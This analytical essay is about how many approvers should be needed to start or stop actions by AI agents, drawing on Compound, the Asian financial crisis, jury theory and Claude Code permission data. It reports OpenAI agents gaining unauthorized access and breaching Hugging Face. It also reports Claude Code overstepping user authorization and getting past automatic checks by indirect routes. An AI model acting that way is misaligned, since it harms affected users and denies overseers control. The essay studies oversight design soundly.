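Compound resembled an AI-run organization in that its contracts handled routine business without people, an approved change made them do something nobody had intended, and the mistake continued by default until enough people approved a correction. The case also shows that delay doesn't require disagreement. Hardly anyone defended the overpayments, so they were outside any gridlock interval, yet they lasted nine days.

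In most other respects Compound had an easier problem than the accounting company would have. Its software was not intelligent, and it did not conceal the payments, find new ways to make them once people noticed, or try to influence the vote. It could pay out only the COMP it held. An AI system that had drifted might find new sources of money, and it might write the reports that the approvers rely on. The error at Compound appeared all at once, while drift is gradual and easier to miss. On the other hand, five approvers in one company can call one another, which the holders of a public token cannot easily do.

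The seven days gave customers time to escape a malicious change, but they also gave thieves advance notice of every repair. In February 2022 OpenZeppelin dealt with a different flaw, in how Compound handled a currency called TrueUSD. A repair by vote would have been public for a week, perhaps long enough for an attacker to work out the flaw and use it. OpenZeppelin instead persuaded the currency's developers to change their own software, which they did within a day of learning about the flaw. A company has the same problem if its AI agents can read pending corrections to their own instructions.

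### What an hour of waiting costs

The accounting company should be able to act much faster than Compound. Suppose each of its five approvers takes two hours on average to answer an urgent message, independently of the others, and that the times follow an exponential distribution. This means that someone who has not answered yet is as likely to answer in the next minute as in any earlier one. While five people have yet to answer, the next reply takes 2/5 of an hour on average. The one after that takes 2/4 of an hour, and so on. If $\tau$ is the average time for one person, the average wait for $k$ of $n$ people is

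$$E[T_k]=\tau\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n-1}+\dots+\frac{1}{n-k+1}\right).$$

The cost of each rule is the wait multiplied by the hourly loss. Compound's customers had wrongly claimed more than $110 million by 3 October, an average of $1.1 million to $1.5 million an hour. The table uses $1 million an hour.

| Approvers needed to stop the loss | Average wait | Loss at $1 million an hour |
|---|---|---|
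| Any 1 of 5 | 0.4 hours | $0.4 million |
| Any 3 of 5 | 1.6 hours | $1.6 million |
| Any 4 of 5 | 2.6 hours | $2.6 million |
| All 5 | 4.6 hours | $4.6 million |

An average rate can understate the urgency. Based on the single claim of $27 million, Compound lost at least $8 million an hour in the first three hours or so. At that rate, waiting for five approvers instead of one would add more than $33 million to the loss. Average waits also don't show how long the wait can get. There is about a 9 percent chance that the slowest of the five approvers takes more than eight hours.

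The assumption that approvers respond independently is optimistic. If all five live in the same city and sleep through the first six hours of an emergency, every wait in the table grows by six hours, so the any-one rule takes 6.4 hours instead of 0.4. Having one approver in a distant time zone would then reduce the delay more than lowering the threshold would.

Response times can also improve with practice. Compound's emergency signers now get a monthly payment and take regular tests of how quickly they can sign, under a plan set out in *Formalizing the Community Multisig* (cylon, PGov and RexShinka, 2025). The plan budgeted $72,000 for eight signers over six months, which is less than five minutes of losses at $1 million an hour.

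### Many to start, one to stop

Waiting costs much more when people are trying to stop a loss than when they are deciding whether to start something. Suppose a new product would earn the accounting company $50,000 a week. Requiring all five signatures instead of one delays it by about 4.2 hours, which costs about $1,200. The extra signatures give four more people a chance to notice a mistake, though they may still miss it, as everyone who voted on Proposal 62 did.

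Requiring three signatures instead of one delays a halt by nearly 1.2 hours, which costs about $1.2 million in each real emergency. The extra signatures would prevent some needless halts, but if a needless halt costs $50,000, they would have to prevent more than 23 for every real emergency to be worth the delay.

This suggests requiring several approvers to agree before the agents start or expand an activity, for example by raising a spending limit, but letting any one approver stop it. A stop must only remove activity, or an approver could rewrite the agents' instructions and call it a stop. By 2022 Compound's pause guardian could suspend functions, but restarting them took a full vote. The power to stop must also cover activities that look harmless, as rewards did at Compound.

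The rule depends on a halt doing less harm than it prevents, which is not always the case. In November 2025 Compound paused withdrawals from three of its markets after a risk adviser warned of a shortage of ready money. The Defiant's *Compound Resumes Withdrawals from USDC, USDS Markets* reported that two of them reopened about a day later. The pause may well have prevented losses, but customers could not withdraw their money in the meantime. For services that people depend on hour by hour, the company could let one approver slow the agents or return them to their last approved settings, and require a second approver for a full stop.

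### Stops that expire

An approver who can halt billing alone has leverage like that of a senator with a hold, but an expiry date can limit it. Lido, another cryptocurrency service, lets designated committees pause parts of its software without a vote. Lido's *CircuitBreaker* sets out the current design, in which a committee can pause each contract assigned to it once, for a fixed 21 days, and needs a full vote to regain the power. Lido chose 21 days to leave room for two consecutive votes, a compulsory four-day delay and a week of analysis. In an earlier design, three of the six committee members could start a temporary pause, and Lido's *LIP-28* required five of the six to make one indefinite.

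At the accounting company, any one approver could stop an activity for a fixed time, and the stop would lapse unless two of the other four confirmed it. A week without billing costs the company $2 million, so a one-day stop would cost about $286,000, which is still a strong threat from a lawyer who wants another $80,000 for the legal department. A six-hour stop would cost about $71,000, which is less than the lawyer wants, as long as the lawyer could not repeat the stop without the others' consent.

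A shorter stop gives the others less time to confirm it. With the response times above, two of four people answer in about 1.2 hours on average, and the chance that they take more than six hours is about 1 in 2,000. But if everyone is asleep, a genuine emergency stop could lapse before anybody reads the message. The company could avoid this by making the stop last until three approvers vote to lift it. This would give the lawyer little extra leverage while the other four were awake, because any three of them could restart billing in a little over two hours on average. The two rules differ mainly when nobody answers. An expiring stop then lets the agents restart, which suits billing, but agents that could publish customer records should stay stopped until the approvers vote.

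Both versions let the other approvers overrule the person who raised the alarm. That protects the company from an obstructive lawyer but not from four colleagues who all want to continue a profitable abuse.

The power to stop a proposal should not expire as easily as the stop itself. Compound later gave its emergency signers a power to cancel malicious proposals that would expire on a set date. According to Compound's *Renew Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2025), the power expired on 17 February 2025, and nobody proposed this renewal until 26 March. It lapsed again that September for at least three days. Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026) then extended it to February 2030. Lido's version seems better because each committee must send a signal at least once a year to keep its power, so an inactive committee loses it but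 an active one does not need a new vote.

### Eleven days before the alert

A quick stop helps only after someone notices the problem. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, most of the delay came before anyone raised an alarm. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the agents' renewed, unauthorized internet access to 8 July. The alert that exposed them came on 19 July. An OpenAI team had noticed warning signs in late May, more than seven weeks before the alert.

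OpenAI began stopping the test runs on the day of the alert but took longer to find everything that had to stop. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that it blocked the test altogether on 20 July and had reports by 23 July that all work using the family of research models was shut down. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the main model involved. It then found one more version from the same family and shut that down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. The four hours between the fastest and slowest rules in the table are minor compared with delays of ten or eleven days.

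These dates come from OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined what the agents did, not how OpenAI responded. METR also found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons it did not know, so a drop in activity is not evidence that somebody intervened.

OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules left some doubt. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and the people who respond can end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It estimates that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it improved its monitors with the benefit of hindsight.

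OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page. If the accounting company did this after 30 minutes, the average wait for a stop would fall from 24 minutes to about 17. The benefit would be larger at night, when, with five approvers asleep, the company would lose money for half an hour instead of more than six hours.

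## One approver or six: Indonesia and Thailand in the financial crisis of 1997–98

Compound's rules delayed an urgent repair, but they also kept anyone from changing the service overnight. The political scientists Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins describe this kind of trade-off as one between decisiveness (the ability to change course) and resoluteness (the ability to keep to a decision).

Haggard and McCubbins, in *Political Institutions and the Determinants of Public Policy*, summarize the argument that a country's decisiveness and resoluteness both depend on its effective number of vetoes. This number reflects how many people or bodies can block a change and how much their interests conflict. If a government has separate branches that all want the same thing, the effective number may be close to one, as with OpenAI's overlapping boards. Many effective vetoes make a country less decisive,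 because laws are hard to pass, and more resolute, because laws are equally hard to repeal.

For example, the accounting company's chief executive might ban its agents from buying customer data on Monday and lift the ban on Friday, when a broker offers a discount. If five people with different views had to agree, the ban would take longer to adopt, but customers would have more reason to believe it would last.

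Cox and McCubbins also expect policies to include more private benefits, such as subsidies and tax breaks, as the number of effective vetoes increases, because each veto holder can ask for something in return for agreeing. They don't think this is always harmful. Such favours may be the cheapest way to get agreement, and a port built in one politician's district can still benefit the whole country.

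### Why both extremes might frighten investors

In *Institutions and Investors*, MacIntyre (2001) used these ideas to explain why the Asian financial crisis hurt some countries more than others. In July 1997 Thailand stopped defending its currency, the baht, and investors began pulling money out of neighbouring countries too. Investors wanted governments to deal quickly with failing lenders but also to keep their promises.

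MacIntyre argues that investors face risk both when a government has too many veto players to deliver reforms, which he calls policy rigidity, and when it has so few that it can reverse itself at any time, which he calls policy volatility. The risk should therefore fall as a country adds its first few veto players and rise again as it adds more, giving a U-shaped curve.

Simple arithmetic can produce such a curve. Suppose each approver at the accounting company accepts 90 percent of good changes and 30 percent of bad ones, independently of the others, and all of them must agree. Out of 100 good changes and 100 bad ones, a single approver blocks 10 good ones and lets through 30 bad ones, making 40 mistakes. Two approvers make 28 mistakes. Six make 47, nearly all of them good changes blocked. The second approver blocks many of the bad changes that the first accepted, but hardly any are left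 for the sixth to block.

MacIntyre compared four countries by the percentage change between 1996 and 1998 in domestic investment, capital inflows and the growth rate of the economy. He used three indicators because no single figure covers all private investment.

| Country | Veto players | Policy during the crisis | Investors' reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 1 (the president) | extremely volatile | most severe |
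| Malaysia | 1 (the ruling party's leadership) | volatile | severe |
| Philippines | 3 (the president and both houses of Congress) | slow but fairly steady | least severe |
| Thailand | at least 6 (the coalition parties) | rigid | severe |

### Thailand could not close its finance companies

Thai governments usually needed six or more parties, and a prime minister who overruled one of them risked losing the coalition. The parties differed little in ideology and competed mainly to win public money for their supporters, so each had a reason to hold out on almost any issue.

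By early 1997 many of Thailand's 91 finance companies were in trouble after borrowing abroad and lending heavily on property. On 3 March the finance minister, Amnuay Virawan, and the head of the central bank gave the ten weakest companies 60 days to raise more capital. Several senior members of the government had interests in some of these companies and blocked the measure, while the central bank kept the companies open with emergency loans. Amnuay resigned in mid-June.

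His successor, Thanong Bidaya, suspended sixteen finance companies on 27 June, including seven of the original ten. On 2 July the central bank, which had nearly run out of reserves, let the baht fall, and the currency immediately lost 17 percent of its value. Chart Pattana, the second-largest party in the coalition, then stopped Thanong from closing or merging the sixteen companies. By late July they had received emergency loans worth about 10 percent of Thailand's annual output. Thanong suspended another 42 companies on 5 August, but the government later extended their deadline without setting a new date.

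Thanong resigned on 19 October, after the government announced a petrol tax and withdrew it three days later. Prime Minister Chavalit Yongchaiyudh announced his resignation on 3 November. Eight months after Amnuay's announcement, the government had still not decided which companies would close. Calomiris and Jaremski (2026), in *The Political Economy of Financial Crises*, argue more generally that delayed interventions and constrained responses can deepen and prolong a crisis.

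### Indonesia could close a bank and undo the decision

President Suharto of Indonesia could set economic policy without anyone else's consent, and at first this looked like an advantage. His government let its currency, the rupiah, float on 14 August 1997. It also raised interest rates, froze public spending for two weeks and postponed expensive building projects, including some that involved his children and friends. At the end of October it agreed to an International Monetary Fund (IMF) programme worth up to $23 billion, and it closed sixteen banks almost at once.

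Then Suharto began to reverse himself. While the government was carrying out the IMF agreement, he signed a decree restarting eight of the postponed projects and seven that were supposedly under review. One of the closed banks belonged to his second son, who soon told reporters that he had taken over another bank. The central bank had drained cash from the banks in August, but from November it lent to them so freely that one bank drew more than five times its capital. Well-connected banks sent much of the money abroad and used it to bet against the rupiah.

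By the end of 1997 the rupiah had lost 54 percent of its value. The economy shrank by 13 percent in 1998, about half of Indonesia's 128 banks closed, and mass protests helped force Suharto out in May. MacIntyre argues that the lack of vetoes was necessary for the reversals to happen. He does not claim that it caused all these outcomes by itself, since corruption and bad judgement also played a part.

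### Malaysia and the Philippines

Malaysia also had one veto player, but it was a group, the leadership of the dominant party, which restrained the prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, a little. In September 1997 worried colleagues persuaded him to retreat from some measures against currency and stock traders. But the leadership was divided. In December the finance minister, Anwar Ibrahim, announced an 18 percent budget cut and then raised interest rates. By the spring of 1998 Mahathir was publicly calling for lower rates and more spending while Anwar was still doing the opposite. In May one businessman complained, "There's a lot of risk that's not quantifiable because of the flip-flops." Mahathir won, imposed currency controls around the start of September and dismissed Anwar a day later.

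A committee that signs as one approver can therefore be as changeable as a single person if control of it passes back and forth between factions.

The Philippines had about as many parties as a Thai coalition, but the president could build a majority in Congress from any of them, so no single party had a veto. Congress missed several deadlines for an income-tax reform that the IMF wanted before agreeing to it on 8 December 1997. The Supreme Court, which occasionally acted as a fourth veto player, struck down a law deregulating the oil industry on 5 November, and Congress passed a replacement early the next year.

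Other decisions needed fewer approvers. The Philippine central bank could tighten banking rules by itself. President Fidel Ramos needed Congress's approval to exceed the budget, but he could spend less on his own, and he cut every department's non-staff spending by 25 percent. Thailand's finance minister, by contrast, had to get each cut past his coalition partners in cabinet.

MacIntyre counts three veto players in the Philippines, but only one could block spending cuts. I think this difference is at least as instructive as the total, because the Philippines may have done better by having different approval rules for different decisions. Three may not be a good number in general.

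### Testing the curve on more countries

MacIntyre acknowledges that four countries are too few to demonstrate anything strongly. Only the Philippines has a middling number of veto players, and only Thailand has many. Without Thailand, the results would suggest that more veto players are better. Thailand was also in trouble before the crisis, with falling exports and a large trade deficit. The Philippines had returned to international capital markets only in 1993 and had built up less short-term foreign debt. But the magazine Euromoney had given the Philippines the worst credit rating of the four in September 1996, so its better result was not easy to predict.

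Later studies used larger samples. *Political influences on the costs of banking crises in emerging market economies* (Angkinand Prabha and Willett, 2008) found that countries lost more output in banking crises when they had either too few or too many veto players, as MacIntyre predicted.

Hicken, Satyanath and Sergenti found less clear results in *Political Institutions and Economic Performance* (2005). They studied 44 developing countries, excluding Thailand, that had fixed or tightly managed exchange rates during the wave of devaluations that began there. They calculated how much each country's average annual growth changed from 1990–97 to 1997–2002, and related that change to the size of its devaluation and its political institutions.

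One of their measures was an index of political constraints, $P$, which averages 0.28 in the sample. If $D$ is the proportional rise in the local price of a dollar, their estimates imply that the devaluation changed later annual growth by

$$D\,(-0.098+0.656P-1.09P^2).$$

The average rise was 28 percent. With no political constraints, a devaluation of that size is associated with annual growth about 2.7 percentage points lower. The loss almost disappears at a constraint score of 0.3 and returns to 2.7 points at 0.6, which strongly supports MacIntyre's curve.

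But on a second common measure, which counts checks on the executive, countries in the middle appeared to do worst, although this result was not statistically significant. In a third test, countries recovered better when the chief executive's party controlled the legislature, which favours having few vetoes. The U-shape therefore depends on how researchers count veto players, a problem that also affects the labour-law studies.

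### Who the approvers have to please

Hicken and colleagues argue that research on veto players neglects accountability. A leader who depends on a few generals or business partners can keep them loyal with private favours, but one who needs millions of supporters can't give each of them much and has more to gain from policies that help the whole country. A leader with that many supporters to satisfy also has a reason to find ways around institutional obstacles.

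The researchers measured accountability by the size of the winning coalition, the group whose support a leader needs to stay in office. Countries with larger coalitions recovered better from devaluations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the harm to growth was no longer statistically significant once a country scored slightly above 0.5. This finding was more consistent than those about vetoes, but it lost significance when the researchers also controlled for the count of checks, which partly measures the same thing. Coalition size also cannot explain why the Philippines did better than Malaysia, because both scored 0.75.

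At the accounting company, accountability depends on who can appoint, pay and dismiss the approvers. If the founder controls all five approvers' jobs, adding a sixth chosen by the founder gives little extra protection. Letting outside shareholders or customers choose two of the existing five might give more, without requiring another signature.

### Approvers who meet again

Scartascini, Stein and Tommasi (2008) dispute the trade-off in *Veto Players, Intertemporal Interactions and Policy Adaptability*. They argue that people who deal with each other repeatedly can be both decisive and resolute, because someone may accept a change that hurts them today if they trust the others to do the same for them later.

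Suppose six department heads decide every quarter how to spend $1 million. Each time, a different department may need the money most. If that department gets it, every head gains $200,000 from the company's better results. Each quarter one head writes a proposal, and some number of heads, including the proposer, must approve it. If they met only once, the proposer would keep nearly all the money and the others would settle for almost nothing, because rejecting the proposal would leave them with nothing.

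Now suppose they meet every quarter and expect cooperation to end for good once they approve a selfish proposal. Before signing one, each approver would want compensation for all the future gains that would be lost. The more signatures a proposer needs, the more compensation the proposer has to pay, and the less tempting it is to cheat. If $N$ people share the budget, $v$ must approve, $\alpha$ is each person's gain from a good decision as a share of the budget, and $\delta$ is the value people place on next quarter relative to this one, cooperation can last when

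$$v\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{N-1}{N}\ \ge\ \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

In this example, a proposer who needs no other signature will cooperate only if they value next quarter at least 83 percent as much as this one. If five heads must sign, the threshold falls to 49 percent. More veto players make the group more willing to move money where it is needed and less likely to move it just because a new person is in charge.

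Scartascini and colleagues studied about 130 countries and found that those with more veto players also had more adaptable policies, a statistically significant result in five of six tests. Policies were no less adaptable in countries where they were more stable. Chile, for example, had a more stable pension policy than Argentina and also adapted it better, while Argentine governments changed their system easily without fixing its main problems. But most of the scores are expert opinions, and an expert who admires a government may rate it highly on everything. The data are good evidence against a universal trade-off between stability and adaptability, but weaker evidence that vetoes themselves make policy more adaptable.

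The accounting company could encourage cooperation by appointing its approvers for several years, because an approver leaving next month has little reason to protect the group's trust. It could also have the same people decide many kinds of request. The model assumes that approvers take turns writing proposals, which would not happen if the AI management wrote them all. Approvers who have learned to do each other favours might also sign things they should refuse.

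### Matching the rule to the decision

Approving a bad change and rejecting a good one rarely do equal harm. The table again assumes 100 good changes and 100 bad ones, with each approver accepting 90 percent of the good changes and 30 percent of the bad. It shows the harm from mistakes in three situations, counting each mistake of the less harmful kind as 1.

| Approvers who must all agree | Both mistakes cost 1 | Approving a bad change costs 10 | Blocking a good change costs 10 |
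|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 310 | 130 |
| 2 | 28 | 109 | 199 |
| 3 | 30 | 54 | 274 |
| 4 | 35 | 42 | 345 |
| 5 | 41 | 43 | 410 |
| 6 | 47 | 48 | 469 |

A change to the AI system's goals belongs in the third column, because bad goals can affect everything the agents do afterwards, including how honestly they report it. Four approvers work best there, and five work almost as well. Lifting a ban, raising the million-dollar payment limit and replacing an approver also need resoluteness, since each removes a protection that people rely on.

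Withdrawing a faulty system belongs in the last column, where one approver does best. Cancelling the agents' passwords, lowering a spending limit and warning customers about an error also call for decisiveness. An ordinary product release, which the company can correct later, is closer to the second column and needs two or three approvers. The exact numbers depend on invented acceptance rates, and approvers who share a briefing would behave more like a smaller group. But the best number would still rise with the harm a bad change could do and fall with the harm from delay.

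Faulty goals are harder to handle because the company has to remove them quickly but choose their replacement carefully. It could let one approver suspend the new instructions and return the agents to the last approved version, then require four signatures for anything new. But the older version must not give the agents more freedom. If the approvers banned the purchase of customer data in January, no one person should be able to lift the ban by restoring December's instructions.

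Suharto's bank closures show why the person who withdraws a system should not be able to restore it alone. A chief executive might withdraw a faulty billing agent on Monday to calm customers, then quietly restore it on Thursday to protect revenue. Restoring it should require as many signatures as its first release did, under the rule that starting an activity takes many approvers and stopping it takes only one.

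The Thai case is also a reason to consider what each approver stands to lose, because some of the ministers who blocked action against the finance companies had interests in them. A head of finance whose bonus depends on a product should have no vote on whether to withdraw it, even if the company values their judgement on everything else.

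## How many bad actions approvers catch: permission prompts in Claude Code

If each of the accounting company's approvers accepts 30 percent of bad changes, requiring two signatures stops about nine in ten bad changes. People who supervise real AI agents seem to catch a far smaller share of bad actions. The best evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent that writes and runs software. Claude Code can show the user a permission prompt and wait for approval before it runs a command or edits a file.

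Users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so that rate alone is not evidence of carelessness. But users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to object to some things. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62 percent of users have at some time switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer.

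In Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, a second AI model checks commands and blocks those that look dangerous or exceed the user's request. Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. It is now the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

To compare people with the automatic check, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. Anthropic then ran the automatic check on the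 same commands.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and the automatic check caught 89 percent. The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's rate did not change.

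The setting was artificial, which could have biased the results in either direction. Having no project of their own to lose may have made the hired testers careless, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so we can't tell from the study whether everyone catches about one in seven or a few careful people catch nearly all of them. Anthropic was also testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It reports that among business customers, users of auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes.

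Anthropic found a smaller difference in real use. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that the automatic check was better than constant prompts, but noted that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

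### An outside test with many more misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results from an independent test of an earlier version. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 tasks whose limits were easy to overstep. In one, a user asks it to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a shared computer system where other people's jobs have similar names. For each task, the researchers had a fixed list of what the agent was allowed to touch.

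The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorized. Auto mode let 115 of these through, or 81 percent. This was partly because it did not check edits to files inside the project folder, on the theory that users could review and reverse them later. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting stored data, it often edited the file that listed the data instead. It used whatever tool was available, and Ji and colleagues do not think it was trying to evade the check. The accounting company's agents could similarly raise advertising spending through purchases too small to need a signature.

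Even among the actions it examined, the check missed 70 percent of the unauthorized ones and wrongly blocked 32 percent of the authorized ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had reported that the earlier version missed 17 percent of 52 real cases of agent overreach and wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions. Ji and colleagues say the two sets of figures are not comparable, because their tests deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They tested one model on invented tasks, and Anthropic has since strengthened the check.

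Both tests could be accurate, because recognizing that a command is destructive is easier than knowing whether the user agreed to it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A human approver may have the same difficulty with a payment that looks normal but goes to the wrong supplier.

### What five signatures would catch

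In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) studied how many members of an organization should have to approve a project when each makes mistakes. They weighed the bad projects that extra approvals stop against the good ones they block and the cost of each evaluation.

Suppose each of $n$ approvers catches a share $c$ of dangerous actions and wrongly refuses a share $f$ of safe ones, independently of the others. If all of them must sign, then

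$$\text{dangerous actions stopped}=1-(1-c)^n, \qquad \text{safe actions refused}=1-(1-f)^n.$$

The table uses the testers' overall catch rate of 13.6 percent and their rate of about 5 percent late in a session. It assumes each approver refuses 3 percent of safe actions. Claude Code's users refuse 3 percent of all prompts, so that assumption would be about right if nearly all their refusals were mistakes.

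| Signatures required | Dangerous actions stopped | Stopped late in a session | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% | 6% |
| 5 | 52% | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 77% | 40% | 26% |
| 16 | 90% | 56% | 39% |

Requiring five approvers would stop about half of the dangerous actions. Matching the automatic check's 89 percent catch rate would take sixteen approvers, who together would also refuse more than a third of the safe actions. If the approvers were tired, matching that rate would take about 43 of them.

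Wrongful refusals matter more when dangerous actions are rare. If the accounting company's agents make 10,000 requests a month and ten are dangerous, five approvers would stop about five of the ten and refuse about 1,400 safe requests. Somebody would probably soon propose removing the signatures. Sah (1991) discusses an engineering theorem that a system of unreliable parts can be completely reliable if it has enough of them. He points out that the theorem requires infinitely many parts, which to an economist means an infinite cost.

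Looser rules stop far fewer dangerous actions. If any four of five signatures were enough, stopping a dangerous action would take two refusals, and the approvers would stop only 14 percent, about the same share as one person would. If any three were enough, they would stop 2 percent. Allowing three of five approvers to act makes drift easier to correct, but when approvers are this inattentive, it also removes almost all their protection against a dangerous new action.

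### Approvers who miss the same things

The calculation also assumes that approvers' mistakes are independent, but Anthropic's figures suggest they are not. The automatic check missed 116 dangerous commands. People caught six of these, though they would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. Adding a person to the check therefore raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943. Some commands were probably harder for both people and the check to recognize.

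Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, extend Sah and Stiglitz's analysis to shared mistakes. They give each approver $i$ a score for a request,

$$Z_i=\sqrt{\rho}\,W+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i,$$

and the approver signs if the score is below a cutoff. The term $\varepsilon_i$ is different for each approver, while $W$ is the same for all of them. $W$ might represent a misleading summary that they have all read. A larger committee can average out the individual errors but not the shared one. If the correlation $\rho$ is zero, the approvers are independent, and as it approaches 1, the whole committee behaves like a single member.

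Li and Hai measured the correlation among 28 AI models that judged facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and answers to trick questions. When they asked one model the same question several times, its errors were almost perfectly correlated, so taking the majority of three answers barely helped. The correlation between models from different families averaged about 0.6. If human approvers were that similar, five of them would stop 34 percent of dangerous actions instead of 52 percent, and sixteen would stop only 51 percent. The 0.6 figure comes from AI models, not people, but the accounting company's approvers could easily be that similar, since they work in one office and read the same papers.

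The five approvers might share blind spots because they all rely on a summary written by the AI management, much as OpenAI's safety committee relies on briefings from company leaders. Fatigue can have a similar effect when all five receive the same sixty requests on a Friday afternoon. An absorbed veto player adds nothing because it wants the same things as the others. An approver who wants different things still adds little if they share the others' blind spots.

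To address the first problem, Anthropic designed its automatic check to read the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot talk it into approving something. In Anthropic's tests, including the explanations and the results of earlier commands made the check less accurate. But leaving them out removes some useful information. For example, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the check cannot tell where the agent got the name.

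The accounting company could similarly have approvers look at different evidence. The head of finance could call the supplier, the head of security could test the software, and the lawyer could read the contract before seeing the AI's summary. That would probably catch more bad actions than adding five people who read the same page. But it would take longer, so it suits new products better than the emergency stops, where delay is harmful.

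### Relying on the other signatures

Approvers can also weaken the protection by reasoning about one another. When a jury must be unanimous to convict, one juror's vote to convict matters only if all the others also vote to convict. A juror with doubts might conclude that the eleven others must have good reasons, and vote with them. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that if jurors reason this way, requiring unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals common. A larger jury may even be more likely to convict an innocent person.

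Signing off on a product has the same structure. Suppose half of the accounting company's proposed products are dangerous, each of the five approvers privately examines different evidence that is right 70 percent of the time, and approving a dangerous product is as bad as blocking a safe one. If everyone else signs only when their own evidence is favourable, an approver whose evidence is unfavourable should still sign. Their signature matters only when the other four have favourable evidence, and with four favourable findings and one unfavourable, the product is about 93 percent likely to be safe.

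Once everyone reasons like this, a signature becomes weaker evidence of safety. The approvers settle into a balance in which someone with unfavourable evidence signs with probability $s$. If the evidence is right with probability $p$, that balance satisfies

$$(1-p)\,[p+(1-p)s]^{n-1}=p\,[(1-p)+ps]^{n-1}.$$

With five approvers and $p=0.7$, $s$ is about 0.58.

| Rule and behaviour | Dangerous products approved | Safe products approved |
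|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5, each approver follows their own evidence | 0.2% | 17% |
| 5 of 5, each approver also relies on the others | 18% | 51% |
| 3 of 5, each approver follows their own evidence | 16% | 84% |

In this example, strategic approvers under unanimity do worse on both counts than a simple majority. With ten approvers, the share of dangerous products approved rises to 20 percent.

People do vote this way in the laboratory, at least in part. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, put volunteers in groups of three or six, varying the voting rule and whether they could talk first. Under unanimity, many volunteers voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own evidence pointed to innocence. But contrary to the theory, groups that needed unanimity made fewer wrongful convictions than groups that decided by majority.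 Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, found that people also vote strategically when nobody tells them how reliable their evidence is, a situation closer to an approver's.

Having people sign in private might not help, because the reasoning does not depend on seeing the other signatures. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* cites a theoretical result that jurors who vote one after another can reach the same equilibrium as jurors who vote at the same time.

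Discussion is a more promising remedy. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) argues that honest voting can be each juror's best choice when jurors can talk before voting, or when disagreement leads to a mistrial rather than an acquittal. Unanimity then leads to fewer errors than any other rule. The accounting company's approvers can talk, and a product they refuse can come back after changes, so Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model is probably too pessimistic about them. But Feddersen has said that unanimity seems to encourage discussion less than some people thought (Chen, *Judging the Jury Vote*, 2002). An approver might also sign without any strategic reasoning, relying on the others' signatures to avoid reading a long document.

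### Holding a veto and using it

An approver's veto stops a bad proposal only if the approver notices the problem and refuses. The spatial model assumes that every veto player does this. Someone who approves everything unread leaves the winset as large as it would be without them, whatever their ideal point is.

A lawyer who signs hundreds of requests unread gives the company very little protection. The company still has to wait for each signature, and the lawyer can still refuse a request in order to bargain.

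People can use a veto well in the right conditions. Some of the 52 real cases in Anthropic's earlier test came from sessions in which an employee had refused a dangerous action. Claude Code's users reject plans about thirteen times as often as individual prompts, perhaps because plans come up less often and raise questions that users care about. This is weak evidence about safety, since a rejected plan may not have been dangerous, but it suggests that what people have to approve affects how closely they read it. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on. Auto mode returns to manual approval after the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

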